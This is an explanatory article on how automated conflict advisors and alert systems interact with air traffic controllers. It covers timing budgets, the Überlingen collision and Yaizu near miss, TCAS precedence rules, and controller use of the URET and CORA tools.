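# When an automated advisor and an air traffic controller reason differently, or the advice comes too late

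## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and how much time an advisor has

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart on the ground, near airports and along the routes between them. Controllers follow each flight on a radar display and tell its pilots, by radio or increasingly by text message, what height and heading to fly and occasionally how fast to go. Software has warned controllers about converging aircraft for decades. More recent software also proposes a manoeuvre to solve the problem, and some experimental systems can themselves send the instruction to the aircraft.

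An automated advisor's proposal helps only if the controller can judge it while the manoeuvre would still work. Controllers have their own habits for resolving conflicts between aircraft, and the software may propose a different solution, or the same one for reasons they cannot see. Checking the proposal takes time, and two airliners on crossing routes get about ten miles closer every minute.

### Sectors, controllers and minimum distances

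A control centre divides its airspace into sectors and puts a small team in charge of each. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) described how this works at Maastricht, a centre that directs flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Controllers there work in pairs. The tactical controller (called "executive" at Maastricht) talks to the pilots and solves problems inside the sector. The planning controller ("coordinating") sits alongside, makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic before it arrives. The researchers based this description on earlier research and on watching two controllers for two hours each. Individual controllers do not always work this way.

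The tactical controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are instructions to fly to a certain level, on a certain heading, straight to a certain point or at a certain speed. The pilot reads each clearance back and then carries it out.

Under Airservices Australia's *separation standards*, as elsewhere, controllers must keep two aircraft a minimum distance apart either vertically or horizontally, but not necessarily both. The usual horizontal minimum is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) en route, meaning away from airports, and 3 around airports, according to *PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010), a study of conflict alerts for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. All miles below are nautical.

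The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet. Above 29,000 feet it used to be 2,000, until regulators halved it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* traces the change to a 1988 study that found the smaller distance technically feasible. According to a regional document from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the reduced minimum applies from about 29,000 to 41,000 feet and only between approved aircraft. Other aircraft at those heights still need 2,000 feet.

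Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to come closer than the minimum separation. If they do come closer, that is a loss of separation. It need not lead to a collision, but it can leave little time to prevent one. Two jets at the same level, each flying 450 knots on tracks that cross at a right angle, are 28 seconds from impact when they are five miles apart.

### Finding a conflict and settling for a solution

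Controllers mostly compare aircraft two at a time. As de Rooij and colleagues describe it, they look at flight levels first, because two aircraft that stay a thousand feet apart vertically need no further thought. Then they look at directions. They work out speeds, which takes more effort, only if levels and directions both leave doubt. Traffic heading one way normally uses odd-numbered levels and traffic heading the other way uses even ones, so an aircraft in level flight can meet only some of the others. Climbing and descending aircraft are harder to judge because they pass through many levels and their ground speed changes. Tracks that converge at a shallow angle are also harder to judge than tracks that cross at right angles.

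Controllers rely heavily on memory to keep aircraft apart. They have what the Maastricht researchers call a library of places where conflicts tend to occur, and a second library of standard ways to solve them. Free-route airspace, where airlines no longer have to follow fixed routes, has made the first library less useful, though most traffic remains predictable. Controllers spot and solve most conflicts when a flight first calls in, well before any alert.

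Controllers prefer solutions that also help the flight progress, such as an intermediate level closer to the one at which it will leave the sector, or a short cut to a point further along its route. They seldom use speed changes, because a cruising jet can fly only a little faster or slower. A new heading works but usually requires a second clearance later to bring the aircraft back on course. Sometimes it is best to wait, because wind or somebody else's clearance may remove a distant conflict.

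Workload affects how a controller resolves a conflict. A busy controller tends to take the first satisfactory solution, add a larger buffer and act at once, to avoid having to keep watching the pair of aircraft. In a quiet hour, the controller may review flights that have no conflict and look for improvements.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis on why controllers reject automated advice, uses a term from psychology to explain that people "satisfice", or settle for a good enough solution, rather than optimise. Conflict-solving algorithms have typically computed one mathematically optimal answer and presented it without explanation, which makes it hard for the controller to evaluate. The controller and the algorithm can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A heading that saves two miles of flying but needs watching for six minutes may be better by the algorithm's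 measure but worse for a controller with fifteen aircraft on frequency.

### Layers of automated help

Several kinds of software work on the same traffic. They differ chiefly in look-ahead time, that is, how far into the future they predict.

| Layer | Typical look-ahead | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours | Flow managers delay or reroute flights so that no sector gets too many |
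| Conflict probe | About 20 minutes | Mainly the planning controller, to find conflicts between planned routes |
| Near-term alert (Maastricht) | 6 minutes | The tactical controller, to solve a conflict in the ordinary way |
| Short-term conflict alert | Up to 2 minutes | The tactical controller, to act on a conflict that may have escaped notice |
| TCAS | Under a minute | The pilots, to avoid a collision |

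The longer predictions depend on the assumption that aircraft will follow their flight plans and clearances. De Rooij and colleagues describe Maastricht's near-term alert, which projects each flight along its cleared route and puts an orange diamond in the labels of both aircraft if it predicts a loss of separation within six minutes. Controllers can use the same prediction to try out a level or heading before they issue it. If a flight is on an assigned heading or has left its route, the tool extends its present track instead.

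Short-term conflict alert (STCA) uses radar data and is the last ground-based safeguard. At Maastricht it flashes two minutes before a predicted loss of separation. EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for such alerts also give two minutes as the upper limit, and they distinguish safety nets such as STCA from decision support tools. A safety net exists only to catch what has gone wrong, and planners must ignore it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. A decision support tool is meant to let controllers handle more traffic, and it may change how they work.

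Two minutes is the most warning these systems are set to give. Aveneau and colleagues grouped Europe's en-route systems into families with settings between 55 and 120 seconds. Across the incidents they collected, the warning came on average only 26 seconds before separation was lost, or 20 seconds near airports. The usual warning is probably longer, because their sample leaned towards serious incidents, though those are the incidents the alert is meant for.

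The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is carried on the aircraft and works independently of ground equipment. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to the closest point of approach (CPA), where the two aircraft will be nearest each other. According to an FAA presentation, pilots first get an advisory to look for the other aircraft 20 to 48 seconds before the CPA, then a resolution advisory (RA), an order to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before it. Pilots must normally obey an RA at once. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists the current version of TCAS and a newer system, ACAS Xa/Xo, as the only systems that meet Europe's equipment rules.

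The time ranges of the last two layers, STCA and TCAS, overlap. Aveneau and colleagues found that the two interacted to some extent under every alert setting they simulated, and concluded that tuning STCA could not prevent this. A controller may therefore be preparing one instruction while TCAS is giving the pilots another, as happened before the Überlingen collision of 2002.

### Acting on approval, or acting unless stopped

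None of the ground-based layers moves an aircraft by itself. Once software proposes a manoeuvre, somebody has to decide how much authority the controller keeps. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

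In air traffic control, these two arrangements are called management by consent and management by exception. If a controller is busy elsewhere and does nothing, the conflict stays unsolved under consent while time runs down. Under exception, the aircraft receives the clearance whether or not the controller looked at it. A count of accepted proposals is therefore weaker evidence of agreement under exception, because a proposal counts as accepted when it goes ahead, even if the controller never agreed to it.

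The National Research Council argued for keeping uncertain and risky decisions at the lower levels of its automation scale. Passing a flight to the next sector has predictable consequences, so a computer can do it. The outcome of a clearance is less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For airspace in which a computer directs some flights and a controller directs the rest, de Rooij and colleagues would likewise require the controller's consent to any proposal that affects one of the controller's aircraft.

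### Different answer, different reasons, too late

Suppose aircraft A and B are in conflict and the controller plans to turn A behind B, but the software suggests climbing B instead. Both solutions would work, but the controller now has to check an unfamiliar one or discard it.

Westin describes an earlier European tool, the Controller Resolution Assistant. Its designers built it from controllers' own rules of thumb, and it offered a ranked list of about four solutions, chosen to suit a large majority of controllers. In small trials, experienced controllers generally liked it, but they doubted whether some of the proposals would solve the conflict, and they spent a good deal of time searching the list for the solution they would have chosen anyway. Preferences also varied by place. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change the aircraft's level.

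Now suppose the software also proposes to turn A behind B. The controller wants this because A is slower, but the software may have chosen it because a third aircraft, C, blocks the other side. A record of the session would show that they agreed. If C then turns away, the software's reason no longer applies but the controller's still does, and the software's next proposal may surprise the controller. Westin calls the automation's reasoning "apparent" because a controller can only infer it from the system's behaviour. Strategic conformance is the degree to which both the solution and the apparent reasoning behind it match the individual controller's.

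The remaining mismatch is in timing. The advisor may propose exactly what the controller would have done, for the same reasons, but only after the controller has done it. Or the proposal may arrive beforehand but take so long to check that the manoeuvre no longer keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Even when the advice is on time, the explanation is late if the controller has to decide before reading it. Westin points out that advice can also come too early, before the controller has formed any view of the conflict. It then interrupts other work, and the controller may accept it blindly because they have nothing to compare it with.

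### The time budget

EUROCONTROL breaks the response to an alert into steps. The controller notices the alert, decides what to do and issues an instruction. The crew hears the instruction, accepts it, reads it back and carries it out, by hand or through the autopilot. The controller then watches the display to check that the aircraft is turning or climbing. Where the aircraft's positions and paths allow, the alert must come early enough for every step through to a successful manoeuvre. When a computer offers advice, the controller must also judge it, which adds a step near the beginning.

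In *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, Krauth, Gaume and colleagues collect measurements of how long controllers and aircraft take to respond. In American simulations from the early 1990s, controllers who received an alert from a prototype resolution tool took 12 to 18 seconds to speak, and about one response in twenty took 30 seconds or more. Analyses of real radio traffic found that aircraft started to manoeuvre an average of 17 seconds after a heading or altitude clearance and 25 seconds after a speed clearance. Completing a heading change took about 69 seconds.

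Aveneau and colleagues found quicker reactions in their incidents, around 10 seconds for the controller and around 10 more for the pilots. These figures need not conflict with those from the radio analyses, which covered ordinary clearances that crews have less reason to hurry. The incident figures come from instructions to avoid another aircraft, most of them given after an alert had gone off.

A simple example shows how much seconds matter. Two aircraft at the same level are each flying 450 knots, or 7.5 miles a minute, on tracks that cross at a right angle, and they will collide in T minutes. One turns by an angle a to pass behind the other. The example ignores wind and treats the turn as instantaneous.

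Each aircraft is 7.5 × T miles from the crossing point, so the distance between them is the diagonal of a square, √2 × 7.5 × T. Seen from one aircraft, the other approaches along a straight line. Because the speeds are equal, a turn of a degrees swings that line by half as much, and the aircraft then miss each other by

CPA = √2 × 7.5 × T × sin(a/2).

To keep two aircraft 5 miles apart at their closest point of approach (CPA), a 10-degree turn must begin at least 5.4 minutes before the collision would occur. A 20-degree turn must begin at least 2.7 minutes before, and a 30-degree turn at least 1.8 minutes before. A near-term alert at six minutes leaves time for a gentle turn that passengers would hardly notice, but by the time of a short-term conflict alert (STCA), the turn must be much sharper.

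The formula gives the same distance for an equal turn to the other side, in front of the other aircraft, so controllers cannot choose between the two solutions by distance alone. According to de Rooij and colleagues, when tracks cross at right angles, controllers usually send the slower aircraft behind the faster one.

If the software does the calculation with 4 minutes left, it proposes a turn of 15 degrees, which gives a CPA of 5.5 miles if the aircraft turns immediately. Every ten seconds of delay reduces the CPA by almost a quarter of a mile, so after 23 seconds the turn no longer gives 5 miles. The typical times above, 12 to 18 seconds for the controller and 17 for the crew, add up to more than that. If judging, speaking and pilot response together take 80 seconds, the same turn gives only 3.7 miles, which is a clear loss of separation.

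An 80-second delay is a slow case. It would take something like 30 seconds for the controller to respond, 30 seconds for the pilot to respond (a cautious value that ICAO's safety panel has used, as Krauth and colleagues note) and 20 seconds to read an explanation. The reading alone reduces the separation by nearly half a mile. Under management by exception, a veto period adds to the delay if the software waits for it to expire before sending the clearance. Real turns also take time, so the true distances are somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

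The software can correct for a delay by calculating the turn for the moment when the aircraft will begin it, but it has to guess the delay in advance, and pilots' delays have proved hard to predict. After 80 seconds, the aircraft needs to turn about 20 degrees instead of 15. If the software allows for 80 seconds and the turn begins after 30, the aircraft pass 6.4 miles apart, which is safe but takes the flight further off its route than necessary. If it allows for the average delay, the slow cases end in a loss of separation. The National Research Council warned in 1998 that designing for median response times leads to very different conclusions from designing for the slowest. Its analysis focused on the margin between the time a person needs to respond and the time available.

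Aveneau and colleagues observed an average warning of only 26 seconds, which would put the two aircraft in the example 54 seconds from collision when the alert sounds. If the controller takes ten seconds to respond and the pilots take another ten, 34 remain. To stay 5 miles apart, one aircraft would then have to turn 111 degrees instantly, which no airliner can do. A 30-degree turn, if it could be made instantly, would still make the aircraft miss each other by about a mile and a half. The controller's instruction can therefore still prevent a collision but not a loss of separation, and it takes effect at about the time the same crew may be receiving a TCAS command to climb or descend.

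## The Überlingen collision: a controller and a machine give opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Everyone on the Tupolev and both of the Boeing's pilots died. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued them an RA to climb. They kept descending, and the Boeing descended too because its captain was following an RA to do so.

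Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from flight recorders, radar data and four interviews with the controller. Either order would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed only that order. EUROCONTROL simulations showed that the two TCAS resolution advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The BFU also judged that the controller's order would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Both aircraft had been cruising at about 36,000 feet and collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed some 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

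### One controller, two workstations

Zurich controlled this part of German airspace by agreement. It rostered two controllers for the night, but at about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge, a practice managers had tolerated for years. (Times are UTC, two hours behind local time.) The other had to do the planning, talk to the pilots and cover part of the supervisor's job. An assistant stayed to help with routine tasks but had no licence to control traffic.

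Technicians were meanwhile changing the sector layout in the centre's computers and had put the radar display into a fallback mode to do so. The controller now had to keep aircraft 7 miles apart instead of 5 and match radar symbols to flights by hand. He also lost the visual short-term conflict alert (STCA) but did not know it, because nobody had told him and the display did not show that it was off.

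The conflict was a simple one. The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50, and 21 seconds later the Tupolev's crew called Zurich at the same level, still 64 miles away. The controller missed the conflict while he was busy with a late Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, which he had to handle from a second workstation with a different frequency and radar scale. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the backup was faulty, so he lost more time trying to ring the airport. The BFU calculated that an ordinary descent would have preserved separation if he had ordered it by 21:33:49, but he ordered it at 21:34:49.

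If the visual alert had been working, the controller would have had a warning about two and a half minutes before the collision and almost two minutes before he spoke. The neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe got an alert at 21:33:24, and controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, hearing first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. Their rules did not let them instruct another centre's aircraft without first coordinating with that centre.

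Zurich's separate aural alert still worked, but it sounded only at 21:35:00, 32 seconds before the collision. The visual alert was based on a two-minute prediction, whereas the aural one sounded only once aircraft were within 6.5 miles of each other. These two were closing at almost 12 miles a minute. The alert sounded once, and nobody in the room heard it. In the BFU's view this made no difference, because the controller had already given his order. The alert would have stressed the urgency but not shown him that the Boeing was descending too.

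### How TCAS chose who should climb

TCAS calculates another aircraft's distance from the time its transponder takes to reply, and finds its bearing with a directional antenna. The reply also contains the aircraft's altitude. Every second, TCAS recalculates the time left to the closest point of approach (CPA). At these heights, it issues a traffic advisory, prompting the crew to look for the other aircraft, 48 seconds before the CPA. It issues an RA at 35 seconds if the predicted vertical distance is still too small.

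When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. TCAS never orders a turn, and where it can, it avoids orders that would make one aircraft pass through the other's altitude. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The calculation assumes that each pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute.

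TCAS is meant to prevent a collision even after everything on the ground has failed, so it takes no input from air traffic control, including spoken clearances. The controller's order could therefore affect the direction TCAS chose only by changing the Tupolev's vertical movement, and the Tupolev had barely begun to descend when the resolution advisory (RA) came. According to TCAS data recovered from the wreckage, it was descending at 155 feet a minute at that moment and at more than 1,000 eight seconds later. If the controller had spoken ten seconds sooner, TCAS might well have directed the Boeing to climb instead.

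### The last fifty seconds

The appendices to the German report give a second-by-second account of what happened in both cockpits and at Zurich. They open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Controller begins ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
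| 36 | Descent begins; RA to climb | RA to descend | Order ends, with the aircraft 7.1 miles apart |
| 32 | | | Aural alert sounds, unheard |
| 29 | | | Controller repeats the order |
| 25 | Crew acknowledges | | |
| 22 | | RA to descend faster | |
| 20 | | | Controller tells the Tupolev of traffic, but on the wrong side |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | Controller does not hear the report |
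| 8 | RA to climb faster | | Radar picture first shows the Boeing's descent |
| 0 | Collision | Collision | |

The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the Boeing for about a minute and three-quarters when the controller told them to descend. They had found it on their TCAS display, which showed no difference in height, and the pilot in the left seat had spotted its lights. By then they expected an order to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, the instructor, who was in command and working the radio, told the pilot flying to descend.

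When TCAS issued the RA, a copilot sitting behind them without assigned duties pointed out that it was an instruction to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying briefly pulled the control column back. This may have been a late response to the RA, though the BFU thinks the pilot was only steadying the descent.

Nobody had acknowledged the controller's order in the confusion, so he repeated it, which ended the argument. The instructor had now heard the same order twice from a person with a radar screen, who added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. By then the Boeing had left that level. The controller also said it was to the right when it was on the left, and the instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky. The navigator made the important observation that the other aircraft was going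 to pass beneath them, but no one responded to it.

The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory a few seconds before the traffic advisory, leaving the captain alone at the controls. The captain disconnected the autopilot within two seconds of the RA and was soon descending at the required rate. The controller's order to the Tupolev was also on the captain's frequency, but its last second coincided with the RA, and the BFU thinks it likely that the captain's attention went straight to the RA. The crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the RA. They could not easily have reported it sooner, because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency for part of that time.

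The controller saw the Tupolev start down, thought the problem was solved and went back to the other workstation, where the Airbus crew was calling. Their call overlapped with the Boeing crew's report. Staying at the first screen would not have helped him much. The radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned altitude, which was within tolerance, and the next update came eight seconds before the collision.

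### Why the instructor kept to the controller's order

The rules of the time were unclear about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict, but a warning never to manoeuvre against an RA was in an annex on technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control and visual lookout as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. A captain who followed that guidance could easily break the manual's own prohibition on any manoeuvre opposite to an RA.

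Training had not settled which order to follow either. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft but had never practised with it in a simulator, and as far as their airline knew, neither had faced a real RA. The BFU gives several possible reasons for the instructor's decision and does not choose between them. He may have greatly trusted controllers, or doubted whether an RA entitled him to disobey one. He may also not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way.

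If he did not know that, his choice looks much less strange. Climbing and descending would both have seemed workable, and he had already begun to descend. He had to climb because the Boeing was descending, but the RA did not include that reason.

Three of the countries involved disagreed with parts of the report, and their objections are printed in its appendices. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed the RA, since they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller told them of traffic above. This helps explain why they kept descending, but not why they first decided to descend, near 36,000 feet and some 16 seconds before that message. Russia also held that the Boeing's crew had heard enough on the radio to avoid the collision, though that is a lot to expect of one pilot during an emergency descent.

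Switzerland wanted the report to add as a cause that the Tupolev had descended through 35,000 feet, the level it was cleared to. The aircraft collided only 110 feet below that level, so levelling off might have produced a very narrow miss. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, thought the report was too lenient on the Swiss air navigation company's management, which had let one person work alone on a night when it knew the equipment would be degraded.

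### The same contradiction over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people, a Boeing 747 that had just left Tokyo and a DC-10, had almost collided near Yaizu in much the same way. Before the investigators reported, FlightGlobal wrote that there was little doubt controllers had confused the two call signs. According to Fullbrook (2002), the 747 continued a descent that a controller had cleared, despite an RA to climb, while the DC-10 followed its own RA to descend. Fullbrook put the distance between them at 10 metres, but other published estimates exceed 100 metres. About a hundred people on the 747 were injured.

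The Japanese investigators found that the ground system's conflict alert had not worked adequately. As at Überlingen, the controllers were still trying to resolve the conflict during the short period when TCAS was also acting.

The pilots could still avoid each other by eye because it was daylight, the weather was clear, and the two captains had seen each other's aircraft from 40 and 13 miles away. At night over Lake Constance, the crews had only points of light to go by. An aircraft on a collision course stays at the same angle in the window and hardly seems to grow until the last few seconds, and at night pilots cannot judge its height. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the other by sight.

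The two cases show that two sound solutions can be deadly when each aircraft follows a different one, but they are too few to show how often crews prefer a controller to a machine. They also suggest that timing matters as much as trust. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed the RA if the controller had not spoken first. By the time the RA came, the crew had already pushed the nose down, and obeying it meant reversing a descent the controller had just ordered.

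The controller and TCAS both gave orders to the same crew, neither had any information about the other's order, and well under a minute remained. This arrangement is peculiar to collision avoidance. When software proposes a manoeuvre to a controller, the controller gives the instruction, so the pilots normally hear only one answer even if the two disagree. Crews could again receive contradictory orders if software sent clearances straight to aircraft while a controller was speaking to them.

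### Putting the RA first

Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, days after Überlingen, and called for resolution advisories (RAs) to take precedence over controllers' instructions. Germany's BFU recommended the same in October, regardless of whether the contrary instruction came before, during or after the RA. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. In May 2004 the BFU was still asking for uniform wording in all ICAO documents and an explicit ban on manoeuvring against an RA.

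European Union law now requires pilots to follow an RA at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This does not apply if following the RA would itself endanger the aircraft. Two decades after the Japanese case, the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still gave following the RA as its most important lesson.

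One drawback of this priority is that TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so a controller may occasionally know about traffic that an RA does not account for. A strict rule also takes a decision away from the captain, who is legally responsible for the flight. The argument for the rule is that each RA depends on what the other crew does. A captain who stops to weigh up an RA makes the other aircraft's RA unreliable too, and has no better information to weigh it against. Crews also have no time for the discussion that the Tupolev's crew tried to have.

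The controller's side of the rule is older. In 2002 ICAO already told controllers not to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported an RA. This could not help at Überlingen because the controller never heard the pilot's radio report.

The BFU also asked Switzerland to keep at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich at all times and to give them a display that showed when the conflict alert was unavailable. It asked that the aural alert keep sounding until the controller acknowledged it.

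### Reversing an RA when one crew disobeys

In 2002, TCAS could already reverse its orders during a manoeuvre. Its designers set strict conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' confidence. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first RA, and at least four had to remain. The predicted vertical distance had to be larger under the new orders than under the old ones. The aircraft that had been higher also had to be more than 100 feet below the other already.

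The Boeing and the Tupolev never satisfied that last condition, because they descended almost level with each other. As the margin shrank, TCAS responded by ordering the Boeing to descend faster and, 14 seconds later, the Tupolev to climb faster. The two units do not coordinate these stronger orders. The Boeing's captain obeyed, which kept the Boeing level with the descending Tupolev.

Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic, known as CP 112, before the accident. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with this change and found that TCAS would have reversed the first RAs. If the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order, their aircraft would have climbed and cleared the Tupolev by enough vertical distance. A later form of the change, which gives some protection to a crew that obeys its RA when the other crew does not, went into TCAS version 7.1. The European Union has required that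 version on existing airliners since December 2015.

### Showing RAs to controllers

The BFU also recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to send RAs to the ground. The Zurich controller repeated his order seven seconds after TCAS had issued the opposite one, which silenced the only crew member who was arguing for the climb. A controller who knows about an RA can at least stop giving instructions. Radio reports come late, and at Überlingen the report took 23 seconds and the controller did not hear it.

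However, a delay of a few seconds could have removed this benefit. If the link had been tied to Zurich's 12-second radar cycle, the RAs would have appeared at about 21:35:00 at the earliest. The controller would have had three seconds to notice them, understand them and stop himself from speaking. After that he turned to the Airbus and might not have seen them.

There are also objections to the display itself. It shows the controller what TCAS has ordered, not whether the pilots are complying. If the Zurich controller had seen "climb" beside a descending aircraft, he would have had good reason to intervene but no safe way to do so. Some RAs require no change of flight path, so showing them all would draw attention to aircraft that are still following their clearances.

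It is harder to settle who is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Under ICAO's 2002 rules, a controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft once it left its clearance to follow an RA, and could learn of this from the pilot's report. An RA symbol on the controller's screen may appear before the pilot has manoeuvred or reported anything. If the controller then stops giving instructions and the pilot ignores the RA, nobody is separating the aircraft. Some control centres have since begun showing RAs to their controllers, but no worldwide rule requires it.

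## Conflict alerts and probes that controllers ignored or had already acted on

At Überlingen the controller had no working visual alert, and nobody heard the aural one. On ordinary days, controllers more often get more warnings than they can use, and they do nothing about most of them. They are usually right not to act, because the aircraft will pass safely or because they have already dealt with the conflict. But an observer can't tell a controller who has good reason to ignore a warning from one who has stopped paying attention to warnings, at least until a real conflict is missed.

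### Predicting from an incomplete plan

A conflict probe predicts where aircraft will be over the next several minutes and looks for pairs that will come too close. The US has used one called the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which the research organisation MITRE developed with the FAA. URET combined flight plans with radar tracks to find conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead (Aviation Today, 2002) and showed them to the controller who assists the one talking to the pilots. Controllers could also test whether a different route or level would cause a conflict before issuing the clearance. European centres have similar tools, known as medium-term conflict detection. Westin places their time horizon between the work of the planning and tactical controllers.

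The software takes each flight's route and level from the computer's records and its position and speed from radar. It then projects each aircraft's position forward in steps, calculates the distance between each pair at every step, and issues an alert if a pair comes within the set limits. Small errors grow over time. An aircraft flying 10 knots faster than predicted will be 2.5 miles ahead of its predicted position after 15 minutes, which is half the usual minimum separation. Designers can allow for this with a wider margin around each aircraft, but then more pairs that would have passed safely set off an alert.

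Software that calculates correctly from perfect speed and wind data can still report false conflicts if the controller's plan is not in the computer. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A to pass behind B and plans to return it to its route four minutes later. The controller does not enter the turn because it will soon be over. If the software extends A's new heading for 15 minutes, it may report a conflict with aircraft C, which A will never go near. If it assumes that A will rejoin its route at once, it may keep reporting the conflict with B, which the turn has solved.

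*Adaptation and adoption of technologies* (Corker, Howard and Mooij, 2005), a field study for the FAA, described how URET produced more false alerts as traffic grew, because busy controllers put more aircraft on temporary headings and entered fewer changes in the computer. The false alerts therefore increased when help would have been most valuable. Controllers also complained of false alerts in sectors where many aircraft climb or descend, and such sectors contribute heavily to losses of separation. URET could also miss conflicts, since some pairs of aircraft that it showed as clear would stay clear only if the controller acted to keep them on their flight plans.

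Typing in every instruction would improve URET's predictions, but it takes time, and a controller may enter a change without telling the pilots. Corker and colleagues saw this happen three times. URET's display made the clearance look complete, but the aircraft carried on as before.

### What controllers did with URET

URET prototypes ran in Indianapolis from 1996 and in Memphis from 1997. By April 2002, according to MITRE, six control centres had the production version. Corker and colleagues visited four centres in 2004 and watched 192 controllers in 18 sectors for just over 48 hours in all. URET issued between 8 and 24 alerts an hour on average, but controllers used the tool to examine only eight alerts during the whole study.

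At those rates URET would have issued between 400 and 1,200 alerts, so controllers examined one in fifty at most. They may have glanced at others and judged them from the radar display, which an observer could not easily count. They tried out routes without prompting only 24 times, though the FAA had cited such trials as one of URET's main benefits.

Controllers mainly used URET for its list of flights, which replaced the paper strips that had held each flight's details. The list needed so much less handling than the strips that one controller could run a sector alone for longer. As a result, the assistant for whom the designers had built the conflict probe was often absent. Corker and colleagues never saw a controller working alone use URET to evaluate a route.

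Bolic and Hansen (2005), in *Automation adoption and adaptation*, likewise found that teams and centres used URET in different ways, many of them unintended. Westin reports that Bolic's study of how controllers adopted the tool concluded that they rejected it in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they manage conflicts. Controllers also found it slow, since its advice often came after they had detected the conflict themselves.

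Controllers in one study complained of false alarms, and those in the other complained of a poor fit with their work. These are largely the same complaint, because controllers solve conflicts with short-lived headings that they do not record, and the missing headings cause false alarms. A better model of how aircraft fly would not remove those alarms. Nobody dealt with this earlier, interviews suggest, because the people involved in URET's development had thought mostly about how to build the system and much less about what controllers needed. The training that Corker and colleagues observed taught controllers how to operate URET but not how to fit it into their existing work.

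It is hard to tell whether ignoring URET's alerts did any harm. Corker and colleagues reviewed reports of losses of separation at four centres from 1999 to 2002 and found no systematic rise or fall as URET was introduced. Where a report named URET as a factor, the usual complaint was trouble finding a flight in the list, which could re-sort itself while the controller looked away. Only 2% of these reports cited a disagreement between the controller and the tool, but a controller who never looked at an alert would have had no disagreement to report. Controllers also had limited immunity for errors during URET's introduction, which gave them a reason to mention URET in their reports.

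### Choosing from CORA's list

URET left the controller to think of a solution. EUROCONTROL's Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) instead offered about four solutions, which it ranked by comparing their costs and values. Its designers thought it reasonable for the list to match the choices of 80% or more of controllers.

Even if CORA met that target, as many as one controller in five could read the whole list without finding the solution they wanted. The others would find theirs, but perhaps only in third place, and a controller who already has a solution in mind gains little from that. This helps explain the long searches in CORA's trials. Controllers there also stopped to check proposals they doubted, and the reading and checking used up some of the time available.

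Controllers in Lisbon and Malmö preferred different kinds of solution, so a single ranking could not suit both. Designers could adjust the ranking for each centre, but Westin objects that this still fits the tool to a group, and two controllers in the same room may solve the same conflict differently. They may also differ over when to act, but the software applies the same threshold to both.

### Why rare conflicts produce many false alerts

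Most alerts can be false simply because most pairs of aircraft in a sector never come near each other. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 pairs are really in conflict. The software detects 95% of these conflicts but also raises an alert for 2% of the other pairs, so about two-thirds of its alerts are false.

- Real conflicts that raise an alert: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Safe pairs that raise an alert: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8
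- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

The software classifies about 98% of all pairs correctly, yet two-thirds of its alerts are false. Better detection would hardly change this:

| Change to the example | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Software detects every conflict | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
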